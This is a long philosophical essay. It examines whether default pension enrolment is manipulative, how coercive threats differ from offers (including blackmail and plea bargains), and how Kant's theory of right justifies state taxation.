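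The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. They intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. She can fall short even by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. A worker who saves only because she never opened the letter may have good reason to save, but she isn't saving for that reason. On Renzo's account, her employer manipulates her only if it intended her to fall short in this way. Usually it didn't, since it would be just as pleased if she read the letter and decided to stay in the plan.

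Other accounts treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) defines it as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or an akratic choice (one that goes against the chooser's own better judgement). Noggle explains nagging as inducing an akratic choice, because the victim gives in although she still thinks she should not.

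On this account, the worker who kept meaning to save was already making a mistake, and the default only keeps her from losing a pension because of it. The worker with the credit card may be making a new mistake. If she thinks she ought to opt out but keeps putting it off, she stays in through the kind of weakness Noggle describes, although the employer did nothing to make her delay. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that paternalistic nudges are meant to correct flawed decisions but rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the flaws. It is therefore unsurprising that a default that helps some people can lead others to make a mistake.

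Trickery accounts also need a standard for what counts as a mistake. In an earlier paper, Noggle used the influencer's own view, so you manipulate someone if you try to make her believe or feel something you yourself regard as faulty. Others use an objective standard. An employer who sincerely but wrongly believes that everybody should be saving is not manipulating employees by the first standard, but may be by the second.

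Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher of manipulation, doubts that the badness of a mistake can explain why manipulation is bad. People often feel violated by manipulation, and this seems to fit the pension, because a worker who learns that her employer was counting on her laziness may resent it even if she ends up richer. Cohen thinks manipulation has no strict definition. On his view, an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine, and much of what he counts as manipulation is harmless. The default would fall in the middle, because it exploits a known weakness but most of its effects are welcome.

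Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The worker's enrolment is not hidden, since she gets a letter about it and the deduction appears on her payslip. But she may not know why she stays, and may believe that she weighed up the plan and liked it. If that makes the influence hidden, then much ordinary charm is hidden influence too. The definition also seems to miss nagging, because people usually notice it.

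People may be able to resist an influence without understanding it, as De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. A worker who cannot pay her rent can opt out without having heard of status quo bias. Simon (2026) reports in *Number of employees saving via AE continues to expand* that the rising cost of living may be behind some decisions to stop contributing. If so, at least some people leave when they have a pressing reason.

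Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a form of carelessness. The manipulator picks a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. An employer who explains the matching contribution, and warns that people with high-interest debts may do better to pay them off first, is not careless in this way. But suppose a civil servant chose automatic enrolment because years of explaining pensions had persuaded hardly anyone to save. He believes people have good reasons to save, but he has given up on showing them those reasons. Klenk's definition seems to make him a manipulator, which is harsh if he still sends out the explanations.

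Sunstein helped to invent the nudge, so he has a stake in the question. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as "capable of reflective and deliberative choice". One of his examples is a subscription that people can start with one click but can end only by travelling to an inconvenient office and sitting through meetings. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) says that automatic enrolment can be theft when the programme takes people's money and time.

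He does not think nudges are manipulative in general, so he needs a way to distinguish the pension from the subscription. The obvious differences are that the pension money still belongs to the worker, her employer adds to it, and she can leave by filling in a form. The one-month deadline counts somewhat against the pension, because it is easy to miss and she may then have to wait decades for her money.

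Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, also argues that objecting to nudging as such is pointless because every choice must be presented in some form. A recruit who has said nothing must be either in the plan or out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into other passengers, but deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but this does not excuse him. Similarly, an employer that leaves its staff out of the plan to avoid paying contributions has chosen a default for its effect and cannot claim that it merely left them alone.

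A third option is to require recruits to say whether they want to join. Carroll, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2009) studied an American company that did this and found that enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when staff had to take the initiative themselves. An employer who wants people to save can therefore raise enrolment considerably just by asking them to decide.

### Whose purpose the worker serves

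Even if the default is manipulative, it may not undermine the worker's autonomy. The American philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulators do not take away their victims' choices and usually depend on the victims to make them. She also denies that an autonomous person would refuse all manipulation, since it pervades human life and is often benign. She suggests that people might hardly be able to fall in love without it.

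One reply is that autonomy requires more than having a choice. A worker who wrongly thinks the pension is compulsory can still leave, but her false belief makes her less able to achieve what she wants. Another reply, about love, is that manipulation that lovers would welcome is not wrongful. The first reply seems right, but it helps the critic of automatic enrolment only where the worker misunderstands something or finds it hard to opt out.

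A pension may even increase her autonomy over her lifetime, because she will depend less on other people at seventy. But most of us would still think it better to get her a pension without manipulating her. This suggests that manipulation can be objectionable even when its victim ends up with more autonomy.

Renzo's explanation draws on Kant's ban on using people merely as means. A manipulator uses someone's capacity to reason and choose for his own ends. Renzo thinks this is true even when the manipulator only wants his victim to get what she wants, because he still imposes that end on her when she should be free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

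Parmer (2023) raises a related worry in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. People can reason well while someone nudges them, because many of the rules of thumb they rely on are good ones, but a designer can then count on their good reasoning to serve his own ends. Suppose an employer has to match whatever its staff save, and sets the default at 3% to keep the bill down. The company then saves money when a worker sensibly takes 3% as sound advice.

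Even a generous employer would have trouble passing Kleingeld's test of actual consent, since a worker's silence is weak evidence that she has agreed. Sophie Gibert, by contrast, thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, much as Fahmy explains using people merely as means by the duties it violates. The relevant right is probably the worker's right to her wages. If so, the employer must justify the deduction regardless of her psychology, and the argument depends on whether the state may require the deduction.

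### Kant's test of publicity

Kant's *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) contains a test that seems well suited to nudges, although he devised it for rulers and treaties. He says that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is "not compatible with publicity". He reasons that if announcing my maxim would make everyone oppose me and so defeat my purpose, they can only be opposing the injustice with which I threaten them. For example, a large state that plans to annex a small one lying between its territories cannot say so beforehand, because the small states would unite against it or other powers would compete to take the territory.

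The lying borrower fails this test. The employer's maxim might be to enrol people because most of them would be better off saving and few will get round to leaving. British governments have said openly that the policy relies on inertia, and nine in ten eligible workers remain enrolled. The employer that chose 3% to save itself money does worse on the test. If it announced its reason, staff might well demand a higher default or raise their own rates, and the employer would no longer save money.

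Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, similarly thinks it is hard to object to a nudge that has a legitimate end and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. But a worker may never hear what a minister says in Parliament. Telling her about the default while she is deciding would be a stricter test, and researchers have tried this with other choices.

George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are about to Be Nudged* (2015), asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors how to treat someone who is too ill to say. Some received a form that favoured prolonging life unless they changed it, and others a form that favoured comfort. The researchers told them about the default either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers, but the default still influenced their choices. In a laboratory experiment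 by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), a default amount also raised contributions to climate protection, and there was no significant difference when participants knew that the default might influence them or knew its purpose.

These results suggest that a default does not depend on people's ignorance in the way a lying promise does. They are also evidence against calling a default hidden influence. But they come from single decisions, so they may not apply to a pension, which takes money every month for years.

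People who know about a default cannot necessarily correct for it. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) found that disclosure made defaults seem fairer but generally did not weaken them. A gym that told its members it relies on their forgetting to cancel would probably still keep most of them. The researchers did weaken defaults by getting people to spell out their own preferences before they chose.

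Kant did not think that passing his test proved a maxim just, because someone with decisive power has no need to hide what he is doing. A robber, for example, does not hide his threat from his victim. This weakness shows in Kant's own use of the test, where people who rebel against a tyrant fail because they must plot in secret, and a ruler who openly promises to execute them passes.

Kant therefore added the positive principle that maxims which *need* publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics, but he put off explaining it. An ordinary default does not need publicity, since it works on people who have never heard of it. A plan that asked each worker what she hoped to live on at seventy before proposing a contribution rate would come closer to needing it, because she could not answer without knowing what the question was for.

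## The robber's threat and what coercion does

A default can influence people who never notice it, but a threat works only if the victim understands it. When a robber says "your money or your life", his victim learns what he wants and what he will do if she refuses. She weighs the $100 in her purse against her life and hands over the money. She may later tell a friend that she had no choice, and the friend will know what she means, but she did have a choice and chose sensibly.

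As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts, Thomas Aquinas distinguished a man whom others drag along by force from one who acts because he fears violence, and held that only the first moves involuntarily. Thomas Hobbes even said that "covenants extorted by fear are valid". The robber relies on his victim's good sense. According to *Claiming responsibility for actions under duress*, coercion by threat, unlike physical coercion, succeeds only if the victim takes part by deliberating. A thief can knock her down and grab her purse without her having to think, but a threat won't work if it is in a language she doesn't speak.

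### Nozick's analysis

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. On a slightly simplified version of his account, one person coerces another not to do something when he aims to keep her from doing it and tells her that, if she does, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to her than not doing it. She must also believe him and refrain, partly to make that consequence less likely. In the robber's case, the victim refrains from walking off with her money.

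*Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on Nozick's essay, explains why he needed so many conditions. Suppose a gunman shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" at a man who stops because he takes this as a warning about a loose rock above him. The gunman has not coerced him. He also fails to coerce someone who understands the threat but stands still only to avoid upsetting the gunman. Nozick added that disobeying must leave the victim worse off. Someone who silences a bore by saying "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" has not coerced him, because the bore would have lost nothing by talking on.

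On this analysis, a threat coerces only if the victim gives in. If she refuses, the robber has only attempted to coerce her, even if he then shoots her. A robber with a toy gun does coerce her if she believes him, although she could have walked away unharmed. The analysis also leaves out direct force, which some philosophers think is a mistake. Police officers handcuff people as well as give them orders, and prisons hold inmates with both walls and penalties for escaping. Scott Anderson, who would count force as coercion, complains in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that recent accounts focus almost entirely on the person coerced and neglect the coercer's powers.

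### The same words as a threat and as an offer

A drug company could also say "your money or your life" to a dying patient, and might be doing her a favour. To see how the robber differs, suppose his victim would pay up to $1 million to stay alive. On a normal evening she walks home and loses nothing. If she obeys the robber, she loses $100, and if she refuses, she loses something worth $1 million to her. She obeys because that leaves her $999,900 better off than refusing.

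A very good offer also creates a large gap, so the size of that gap does not make the robber's proposal a threat. Under a test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from the literature, a proposal is a threat if the outcome she likes less is worse than a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. The outcome she likes less costs her $1 million and a normal evening costs her nothing, so the robber is threatening her.

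Suppose the patient also values her life at $1 million, and the company will sell her the cure for $100. Like the robber's victim, she loses $100 if she accepts and $1 million if she refuses. But she was already going to die of the disease, so refusing leaves her no worse off than before, and the company has made her an offer. The two proposals differ only in their baselines.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either what is likely to happen or what people ought to do, and in Nozick's own example of a slave, the two meanings give different baselines. An owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does a certain task. Suppose a beating lowers the slave's well-being by 10 units and the task lowers it by 2. If he refuses, he ends up at minus 10, as he would on any other day, so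 judged by what normally happens, the owner has made him an offer. But the slave is owed a life without beatings, which puts the moral baseline at zero. Refusing leaves him 10 units below that baseline, so judged by what he is owed, the owner is threatening him.

Surely the owner is threatening the slave. Nozick reached this verdict by saying that when the two baselines diverge, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten. This seems an odd reason. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and suggested that they should always determine the baseline. But most of us would prefer free electricity, and a company that threatens to cut off customers who don't pay is not coercing them in any ordinary sense.

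Nozick's rule also gives a doubtful result when a drug dealer who normally sells to an addict for money one day demands that the addict beat somebody up instead. Nozick thought the dealer was threatening to withhold the drug. The handout argues that the dealer has changed the terms of his offer, as a baker does when he raises the price of bread. Another handout from the course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), attributes a similar point to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

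A purely statistical baseline also gives absurd results. Suppose a man in a boat tells a drowning swimmer that he will pull him out for a large sum. By this standard, he is making a threat if people in the area usually rescue swimmers for nothing, but an offer if they usually let swimmers drown. It is hard to believe that his neighbours' callousness could turn his threat into an offer.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard modern treatment, uses a moral baseline to define threats. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than you ought to be, usually because the other person proposes to violate your rights. The threat coerces you only if you also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but the same is hardly true if he is told to murder someone.

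This account works well for the robber, the slave and the drug dealer, and probably for the boatman if he has a duty to help. But it requires us to know what people owe each other before we can tell who is threatening whom, just as Fahmy needed an account of people's duties before she could say who was using whom merely as a means. It also makes it awkward to speak of justified coercion, such as the enforcement of just laws. And it does not yet explain what is wrong with a threat that is never carried out, as when the robber gets his $100 and goes home without shooting his victim.

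### Pressure and lost options

The robber's threat may coerce his victim by overwhelming her will. Frankfurt held that a threat coerces someone only if it gives her an irresistible desire to avoid the penalty, and she would prefer not to be moved by that desire. In *On the moral objection to coercion*, Stephen White objects that people who pay to stay alive do not usually regret wanting to live. They wish the robber had never appeared, but they fully endorse the motive they act on.

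How much pressure a threat creates also seems to vary independently of whether the threat is wrong. Suppose a supervisor wants a report by the end of the day. She may threaten to fire her employee if it is late, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres. The second threat wrongs him even though it puts less pressure on him. He might find it much easier to defy, because replacing the tyres would cost him less than losing his job.

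The robber also leaves his victim with only one decent option, but Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, points out that bad luck can do the same. A hiker lost on a freezing night may have nothing dry enough to start a fire except the money in his wallet. Like the robber's victim, he has to give up his money to stay alive, but nobody has wronged him. People also often reduce one another's options without wronging anyone, as when the best candidate for a job applies for it. These cases suggest that we need to look at how the victim lost her options, though they don't show that the loss itself is irrelevant.

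### Threatening what one may not do

The supervisor's two threats, like the coach's threat of extra laps, each seem to be as permissible as the threatened act. She may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't do his work because she may fire him for that, but she may not threaten to damage his car because she may not damage it. Similarly, a private investigator may tell you that she won't look for your stolen jewels unless you pay her $1,000, but a police detective who says the same thing wrongs you because she has a duty to look for them.

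It is harder to explain why threatening to do something wrong should itself be wrong. Vinit Haksar suggested that someone who makes such a threat is ready to do wrong, and that this readiness is itself wrong. But a robber whose gun is unloaded isn't ready to shoot anyone, and his victim has much the same complaint as if it were loaded. She would hardly say that his main wrong was lying to her. Benjamin Sachs argues in *Why Coercion Is Wrong When It's Wrong* that a person who announces a conditional intention to do wrong gives himself a motive to adopt that intention. This is a good reason to discourage threats, but it doesn't explain the case of the unloaded gun either. Neither explanation has much to do with the $100, since a man who announced that he was going to shoot somebody would be just as ready to do wrong without getting anyone to do anything for him.

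Pallikkathayil (2011), in *The Possibility of Choice*, argues that the wrong the robber threatens prevents the victim from consenting. She is entitled to keep both her money and her life, and the robber takes that option away. Because she lacks an option she is entitled to have, handing over the money does not count as exercising her authority over it. This explains why he gains no right to the $100 even though she gave it to him deliberately. It also explains why the coach's threat is different, since the players were never entitled to turn up late and avoid the laps. In Pallikkathayil's view, making someone's consent impossible in this way treats her merely as a means.

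White doubts that losing an option you are entitled to always invalidates your consent. Suppose a property appraiser promises to come on Thursday, then cancels for her own convenience and proposes Wednesday instead. She may have wronged you, but if you agree to Wednesday, she enters your house with your consent. One could answer that the robber takes away his victim's safety to make her pay, while the appraiser did not cancel Thursday to make you accept Wednesday. That seems right, but we then have to explain what is wrong with taking away an option to get someone to agree.

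White's own explanation is that the robber shifts a responsibility onto his victim. He is responsible for making sure that he does not murder anyone. By telling her that he will shoot unless she pays, he refuses to do this himself and leaves it to her to prevent the murder. He still has his duty, and he is to blame if he shoots her, but she now has a responsibility that she should never have had to bear. White compares this to theft, in which the thief comes to possess an object he has no right to.

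This may sound strained when the victim's own life is at stake. White makes it more convincing by imagining a robber who threatens to shoot a stranger unless you hand over your wallet. The robber has made the stranger's survival partly your business. You can't responsibly decide what to do with your money without considering the stranger, and people could reasonably criticise you if you refused out of indifference to him.

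The account also distinguishes threats from warnings. If a friend tells you that Ralph punches anyone who mentions his nose, you will probably keep quiet about it, and you will have one more thing to think about when you talk to him. But your friend has not disowned any responsibility of her own, as Ralph would if he made the threat himself. The coach does not disown any responsibility either, since she was never obliged to excuse late players from running laps and can honestly tell them that they decide when they arrive. The robber can't honestly say that his victim decides whether he shoots her.

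### The robber's power over his victim

Some philosophers think the central wrong of coercion is that the victim becomes subject to another person's will. In Lovett's version, people have a claim against being under someone's unequal power, as slaves are under their master's, and coercion is wrong because it creates such inequality. On his definition, you have power over someone to the extent that trying to get her to do something makes her more likely to do it, and you have more power the less burdensome it is for you to try. Once the robber has drawn his gun, he can make his victim jump or dance as easily as he can make her pay, and she has no comparable control over him.

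One objection Lovett raises to his own view is that a robbery might briefly make two people more equal, as when the victim is the mayor and the robber is a man whom society has left with almost no power. Lovett answers that inequality at one time does not cancel out inequality at another. If one Viking enslaves another for twenty years and then becomes his slave for twenty, they have had two objectionable relationships rather than a single equal one.

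The other objection is that a man who walks past you with a gun in his pocket seems to have as much power over you as a man who is robbing you, since he could rob you too. Lovett replies that drawing the gun is risky, because the robber may go to prison, the victim may shoot back, and the robber may become a murderer. These risks limit his power until he draws the gun. After that he has already taken them on, and giving further commands adds little risk.

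This makes the wrong depend on the robber's circumstances in an implausible way. A fugitive who already faces life in prison and doesn't care whether he lives has little to lose by drawing his gun. If he walks past you with the gun in his pocket, he seems to do nothing like the wrong of robbing you, yet on Lovett's view he already has most of his power over you. Lovett accepts a similar result about a king who beheads people on a whim. When the king tells his jester to be funny or die, Lovett thinks the explicit threat adds little or nothing to the wrong. That is easier to believe about a king whose whole court fears him than about a stranger nobody has noticed.

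Lovett can allow the coach's threat. He thinks people who voluntarily join a relationship, such as student and teacher, waive their claim against unequal power, and the same could hold for joining a team. He also accepts that two gunslingers who threaten to shoot each other over any show of disrespect do not wrong each other by doing so, because they have equal power. But each has to watch his words to avoid being murdered, and it seems each could complain of that whether or not the other could too.

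### A reason of her own

Julius's criticism of coercion starts from the victim's reasons. Under his principle of independence, I may do something to get you to act in a certain way only if I am justified in believing that it helps you act on reasons that you take to be sufficient and that do not depend on my trying to get you to act. The robber breaks this principle because his victim's only reason to give him $100 is his threat. He would break it even if he meant to send the money to a famine relief fund to which she ought to have donated anyway, because she pays to stay alive and he has not helped her act on any good reason she had to donate.

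Of all these accounts, Julius's comes closest to treating coercion as the opposite of deciding together. *Reconstruction* (Julius 2022) argues that a person acts freely by acting for good reasons, and that in the presence of other people she must act for reasons she shares with them. The robber gives his victim a reason to do what he wants, but no reason to want it done.

Lovett objects that the principle forbids ordinary requests. Suppose your brother is about to lose his house and asks you for a loan. You might have no reason to offer one until he asks, because he would find unrequested help condescending. Your reason then depends on his trying to get a loan from you, but he does not wrong you by asking. Julius can reply that your main reason is that your brother may lose his house, which is true whether or not he asks. He makes it easier for you to act on that reason by telling you he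 would welcome help, which the principle allows.

The coach is a harder case. She threatens her players with laps because she doubts that the value of starting on time will get them out of bed. White points out that she deliberately adds a new reason, and he thinks she plainly does not wrong them. One could try to defend her by supposing that the players want a punctual team and would agree to a rule that helps them when they feel lazy. The laps would then serve an end they share with her. But White's objection still applies to a player who hates the rule and turns up only because of it. Many would say that the coach may threaten him too. If they are right, the principle is too strict as a test of whether a threat is permissible. She and the reluctant player may still not be acting together in the way that she and the others are.

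### Blackmail and plea bargains

In White's example, Red discovers that Gold is having an affair. Suppose Red is permitted either to tell Gold's spouse or to keep quiet. He is still not permitted to demand money for his silence. This is awkward for the view that a threat is wrong only because the threatened act is wrong. It is also awkward for Pallikkathayil's view, at least if Gold was never entitled to Red's silence, because Red then has not taken away any option she was entitled to.

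White answers that telling the spouse would cause a lot of pain, so Red is responsible for judging whether there is sufficient reason to do it. When Red asks for money, he lets that judgment depend on whether Gold pays. White says this explains why it seems less objectionable for Red to threaten to tell the spouse unless Gold confesses herself. Red could make that threat and still have thought seriously about whether the spouse should know.

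White gives a similar explanation for the case of a man who threatens to burn the only copy of his own book unless you go on a date with him. He has every right to burn the book, but he should not make you responsible for stopping him from ruining his career.

Lovett thinks that blackmail wrongs its victim in the same way as robbery, by putting her under someone's power. He adds that because blackmail is illegal and invites retaliation, the blackmailer has more power once he has made his threat and taken those risks. But Red has the same power over Gold whether he demands money or a confession, so Lovett would need something else to explain why the two demands seem so different. Julius's principle explains the difference somewhat better, because Gold has no reason of her own to pay Red but may well have one to be honest with her spouse. However, if she confesses only because Red will otherwise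 tell her spouse, Red still seems to break the principle.

Plea bargains look like the coach's threat at first. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes*, a Kentucky prosecutor proposed five years in prison if the defendant, Hayes, pleaded guilty to forgery. If Hayes refused, the prosecutor would also indict him as a habitual criminal, a charge that carried a life sentence, because he had two earlier felony convictions. The US Supreme Court held that the threat was constitutional because the prosecutor was permitted to seek the second indictment anyway. Hayes received an offer if we use a moral baseline that takes the same view. If we use a predictive baseline, whether he received an offer or a threat depends on what the prosecutor would have done without bargaining. If the prosecutor would have charged only the forgery, he was threatening to make Hayes much worse off.

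White counts such threats as permissible in normal circumstances if the prosecutor has good reason to believe that the defendant is guilty of the other crimes. But his explanation of blackmail casts some doubt on this. A prosecutor is responsible for judging whether a life sentence would be just. If he thinks it would be, it is hard to see why a guilty plea should reduce it to five years, and if he thinks it would not be, he should not seek it. In either case, his decision depends on the plea when it should depend mainly on the defendant's crimes, much as Red's decision about whether Gold's spouse should know depends on Gold's money.

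The prosecutor could reply that, unlike Red's wish for money, sparing witnesses and saving the court's time are proper reasons to seek a guilty plea. This would justify some reduction in the sentence, though probably not the difference between five years and life. A prosecutor may also be wrong about who is guilty, and an innocent man with the same record could sensibly take the five years for much the same reason that the robber's victim hands over her $100.

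## The tax demand and the authority of the state

A tax demand looks rather like a robber's. It states a sum, and if the taxpayer ignores it, officials can take the money from her wages or bank account and may eventually send her to prison. They can do this even if she never agreed to be taxed. Yet most people think they have a duty to pay their taxes and no duty to pay a robber.

Spending the money well does not do much to justify taking it, since a robber who gives his takings to famine relief is still a robber. Giving the taxpayer roads and hospitals in return does not seem to be enough either, since a window cleaner who washes your windows unasked may not take his fee from your wallet. The taxpayer may have a moral duty to contribute, but the Canadian philosopher Arthur Ripstein observes that almost nobody thinks we may force people to do what they ought to do just because something important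 is at stake. For example, the police may not force you to visit your dying father, even if you have a duty to go.

Kant gives his own answer in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), also translated as *The Science of Right*. He starts with what private people may force one another to do and argues that they cannot settle this rightfully until they share a state. Ripstein reconstructs the argument in *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (2009).

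### From independence to property

Kant's argument starts from independence, which he calls the only innate right. Each person has this right so far as it is compatible with everyone else's independence under a universal law. It is innate because nobody has to do anything to acquire it. It is also equal, so others cannot bind you to more than you can bind them to in return.

This right protects your body and whatever you are holding. Someone who snatches an apple from your hand interferes with your body. Once you put the apple down, he can take it without touching you, and a farmer cannot hold a field in his hand. Kant argues that it must still be possible to own things that you are not holding because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, a ban on owning usable things would put them beyond rightful use and so restrict freedom for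 no reason.

Kenneth Westphal, another Kant scholar, objects that this supports only a right to use things, not to own them. James (2016), in *Independence and Property in Kant's Rechtslehre*, also finds nothing in Kant's principles that favours private property in every possible case. But even villagers who share a plough need to know whose turn it is, and someone who takes another villager's turn can wrong him without touching him. The rest of Kant's argument may therefore apply to them too.

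### Two honest neighbours

Suppose two farmers settle in a valley with no government, and each fences a field. Kant thinks their claims to the land are one-sided, insecure and indeterminate, however decent the farmers are.

The claims are one-sided because when the farmer fences the field, he imposes a new duty on everyone else without asking them. They must keep out even when he is miles away. John Locke, who held that people come to own land by working on it, required them to leave "enough and as good" for others. Ripstein replies that this requirement makes the duty less burdensome but does not explain how one person could impose it on another.

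A. John Simmons, a Lockean political philosopher, answers that people impose such duties all the time. Someone who takes over a public tennis court to practise her serve obliges others not to interfere, and so does someone who makes a will or patents an invention. A collector who buys a rare stamp frustrates everyone who was saving up for it. Ripstein thinks these examples support Kant. Public tennis courts, wills and patents all depend on institutions that give people the power to bind others. The stamp collector imposes no new duty, because the others already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to someone else. Ripstein seems right about these examples. A Lockean could still insist that others simply have to respect a field that someone has cleared and planted, but he would then have to explain why one person's work binds everyone else.

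The claims are insecure because neither farmer has any assurance that the other will respect his field. A farmer with guard dogs and weapons can take his neighbour's crops without fear of losing his own. Kant holds that without this assurance neither is obliged to leave the other's things alone, since doing so would only put his own property at the other's service. Thomas Hobbes had worried that people without a government would not keep agreements for fear of being cheated, but Kant says his point holds "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Even if your neighbour is kind, the security of your crops depends on her staying kind.

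This part of the argument is less convincing. It seems odd that I may take your turnips because I can't be sure you will leave mine alone, especially if you have done so for twenty years. Ripstein softens the conclusion by saying only the enforceable duty disappears. I may still have an ethical duty to leave your turnips alone, but you may not use force to make me do so when you aren't holding them.

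Finally, the claims are indeterminate. Suppose a flood moves the stream twenty metres. One farmer honestly believes that the boundary is wherever the stream runs, and the other that it is where the stream ran when they arrived. They cannot deduce who is right from the idea of ownership. Many legal systems have adopted the sensible rule that a boundary moves with a stream that shifts gradually but not with one that suddenly changes course. Similarly, if I accept your offer by post, the law has to specify whether our contract is formed when I send the letter or when you receive it.

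One farmer might give way because the strip is not worth a quarrel. That may be prudent, but the boundary would then depend on who cared less or was less able to use force. They could ask a third farmer to arbitrate, but she has no more authority than they have, and the loser can ignore her. Locke thought that people needed judges because they are biased in their own favour, but Kant thought that even two perfectly fair-minded people would need one.

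### A will that speaks for everyone

Kant's solution is what he calls an omnilateral will, one that represents everyone under common law. A legislature sets the rules for acquiring land, a court decides where the boundary runs, and an executive enforces the decision. The court may be wrong, but its decision is final because it has authority to decide for both farmers. When one of them registers a field under such a law, he still acts on his own initiative, but he uses a power he holds in everyone's name, including his neighbour's.

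His neighbour may ask when he conferred this power. Kant does not claim that he ever did. Kant treats the social contract as an idea of reason for judging laws, and a law is unjust if "a whole people could not possibly give its consent to" it. Hereditary privileges fail this test because people outside the privileged class could not rationally accept them. A fairly distributed war tax passes even if every citizen opposes the war, because the government may have good reasons for the war that they do not know.

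This is a test of possible consent. Philosophers dispute whether Kant meant such a test to govern how individuals use each other, but he plainly applied it to laws. The test permits a great deal, as the war tax shows, and Kant left it to the lawmaker to decide whether a law passes it. He preferred elected representatives, but thought even a monarch could make laws in the name of the whole people.

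Kant still has to show that the force behind these laws is consistent with freedom. He relies on the idea that force may be used to hinder a hindrance to freedom. Ripstein illustrates this with a man who takes your coat by mistake. You may take it back even if he objects and still believes it is his. You have not made him worse off in the relevant sense, since the right comparison is with his not having your coat. A court that makes a debtor pay does much the same thing.

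The taxpayer, however, has not taken anyone's coat, so Kant needs a further claim, that people who cannot avoid each other may force one another to enter a state. A farmer who refuses to accept any common judge is claiming the right to settle disputes by his own judgement and force. His neighbour may therefore make him accept a court, and presumably pay his share of the judge's salary.

The robber decides for himself what his victim must give up and then enforces his own decision, whereas a tax official applies a general rule that she did not make and that binds her too. If she demands an extra £50 for herself, she is acting like the robber. But this argument justifies taxes that pay for courts and police more clearly than it justifies a tax to build an opera house.

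### Ten hours' pay

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour, appealing to the Kantian principle that people are ends and not merely means. Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at £20 an hour and pays a flat tax of 25 per cent. The state takes £200 of her weekly £800, which is ten hours' pay. Over 48 working weeks, she works the equivalent of twelve full weeks for purposes the state has chosen. If the state had ordered her to spend ten hours a week scrubbing floors in a public hospital without pay, most of us would call that forced labour.

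One reply is that nobody tells her what job to do or whether to work at all. If she cuts her week to 30 hours, her tax falls to £150, and if she earns nothing, she pays nothing. Nozick thought that others are still forcing her if they violate her rights by leaving her a choice only between paying the tax and living at subsistence level. But he assumes that the tax violates her rights, which it does only if she was entitled to the whole £800. As with the slave whose owner offers him a day without a beating, we need a moral baseline to say what the threat takes from her.

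Nozick also asked why a man who has to earn money for a cinema ticket should be required to help the needy, when a man who is happy watching sunsets is not. This is a fair objection to taxing earnings, but not to taxing inherited land, since a land tax takes nobody's working hours.

Many philosophers deny that the woman has a right to her pay before tax. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), argue that people earn their incomes within a system of contract law, company law, banks and police, all of which depend on taxes. On their view, she did not own the £800 before the state took part of it. Ripstein gives a Kantian version of this argument. The right of the rich to have the state keep others away from their wealth depends on a general will to which everyone can agree, so the state may require the rich to support fellow citizens who have nothing.

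The libertarian can answer that protecting something does not give you a share in it. If a bodyguard saves my watch from thieves, he can charge his fee, but he does not own part of the watch. Police also protect people from assault, yet this gives the state no claim to their bodies. The woman earned her pay with her own body and skill, and Kant himself thinks that her right to her person does not depend on any act of the state.

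This rejoinder is effective against the idea that the state may distribute all income as it pleases. Kant does not hold that view, at least on Ripstein's reading, since even a legislature may not abolish property altogether or treat it as just a tool of policy. But the rejoinder does not show that she owns the whole £800. She may refuse to work because she has a right to her body, but her right to the £800 is a contractual claim on her employer, and on Kant's view such claims need public law.

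Taking money is arguably much less invasive than taking labour, but Ripstein admits that this is largely a difference of degree, since states conscript people to fight wars and forest fires, just as they commandeer cars. Nozick could accept the comparison and condemn all of these practices.

### How much a Kantian state may tax

Kant thought the state could tax people to support the poor and to fund foundling hospitals, which took in abandoned babies. In *Kantian Individualism and Political Libertarianism*, Otteson argues that Kant was wrong about this. Otteson accepts a state that protects people's freedom from invasion by others, because all rational agents have reason to support such a state. Poor relief goes further, and he thinks it wrongs both its recipients and the taxpayers who fund it.

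He argues that it wrongs the recipients by shielding them from the consequences of their mistakes, which deprives them of a chance to learn. This argument fits foundling hospitals poorly, since an abandoned baby has not made any mistakes. It is also doubtful in the case of an adult who loses her job when a factory closes.

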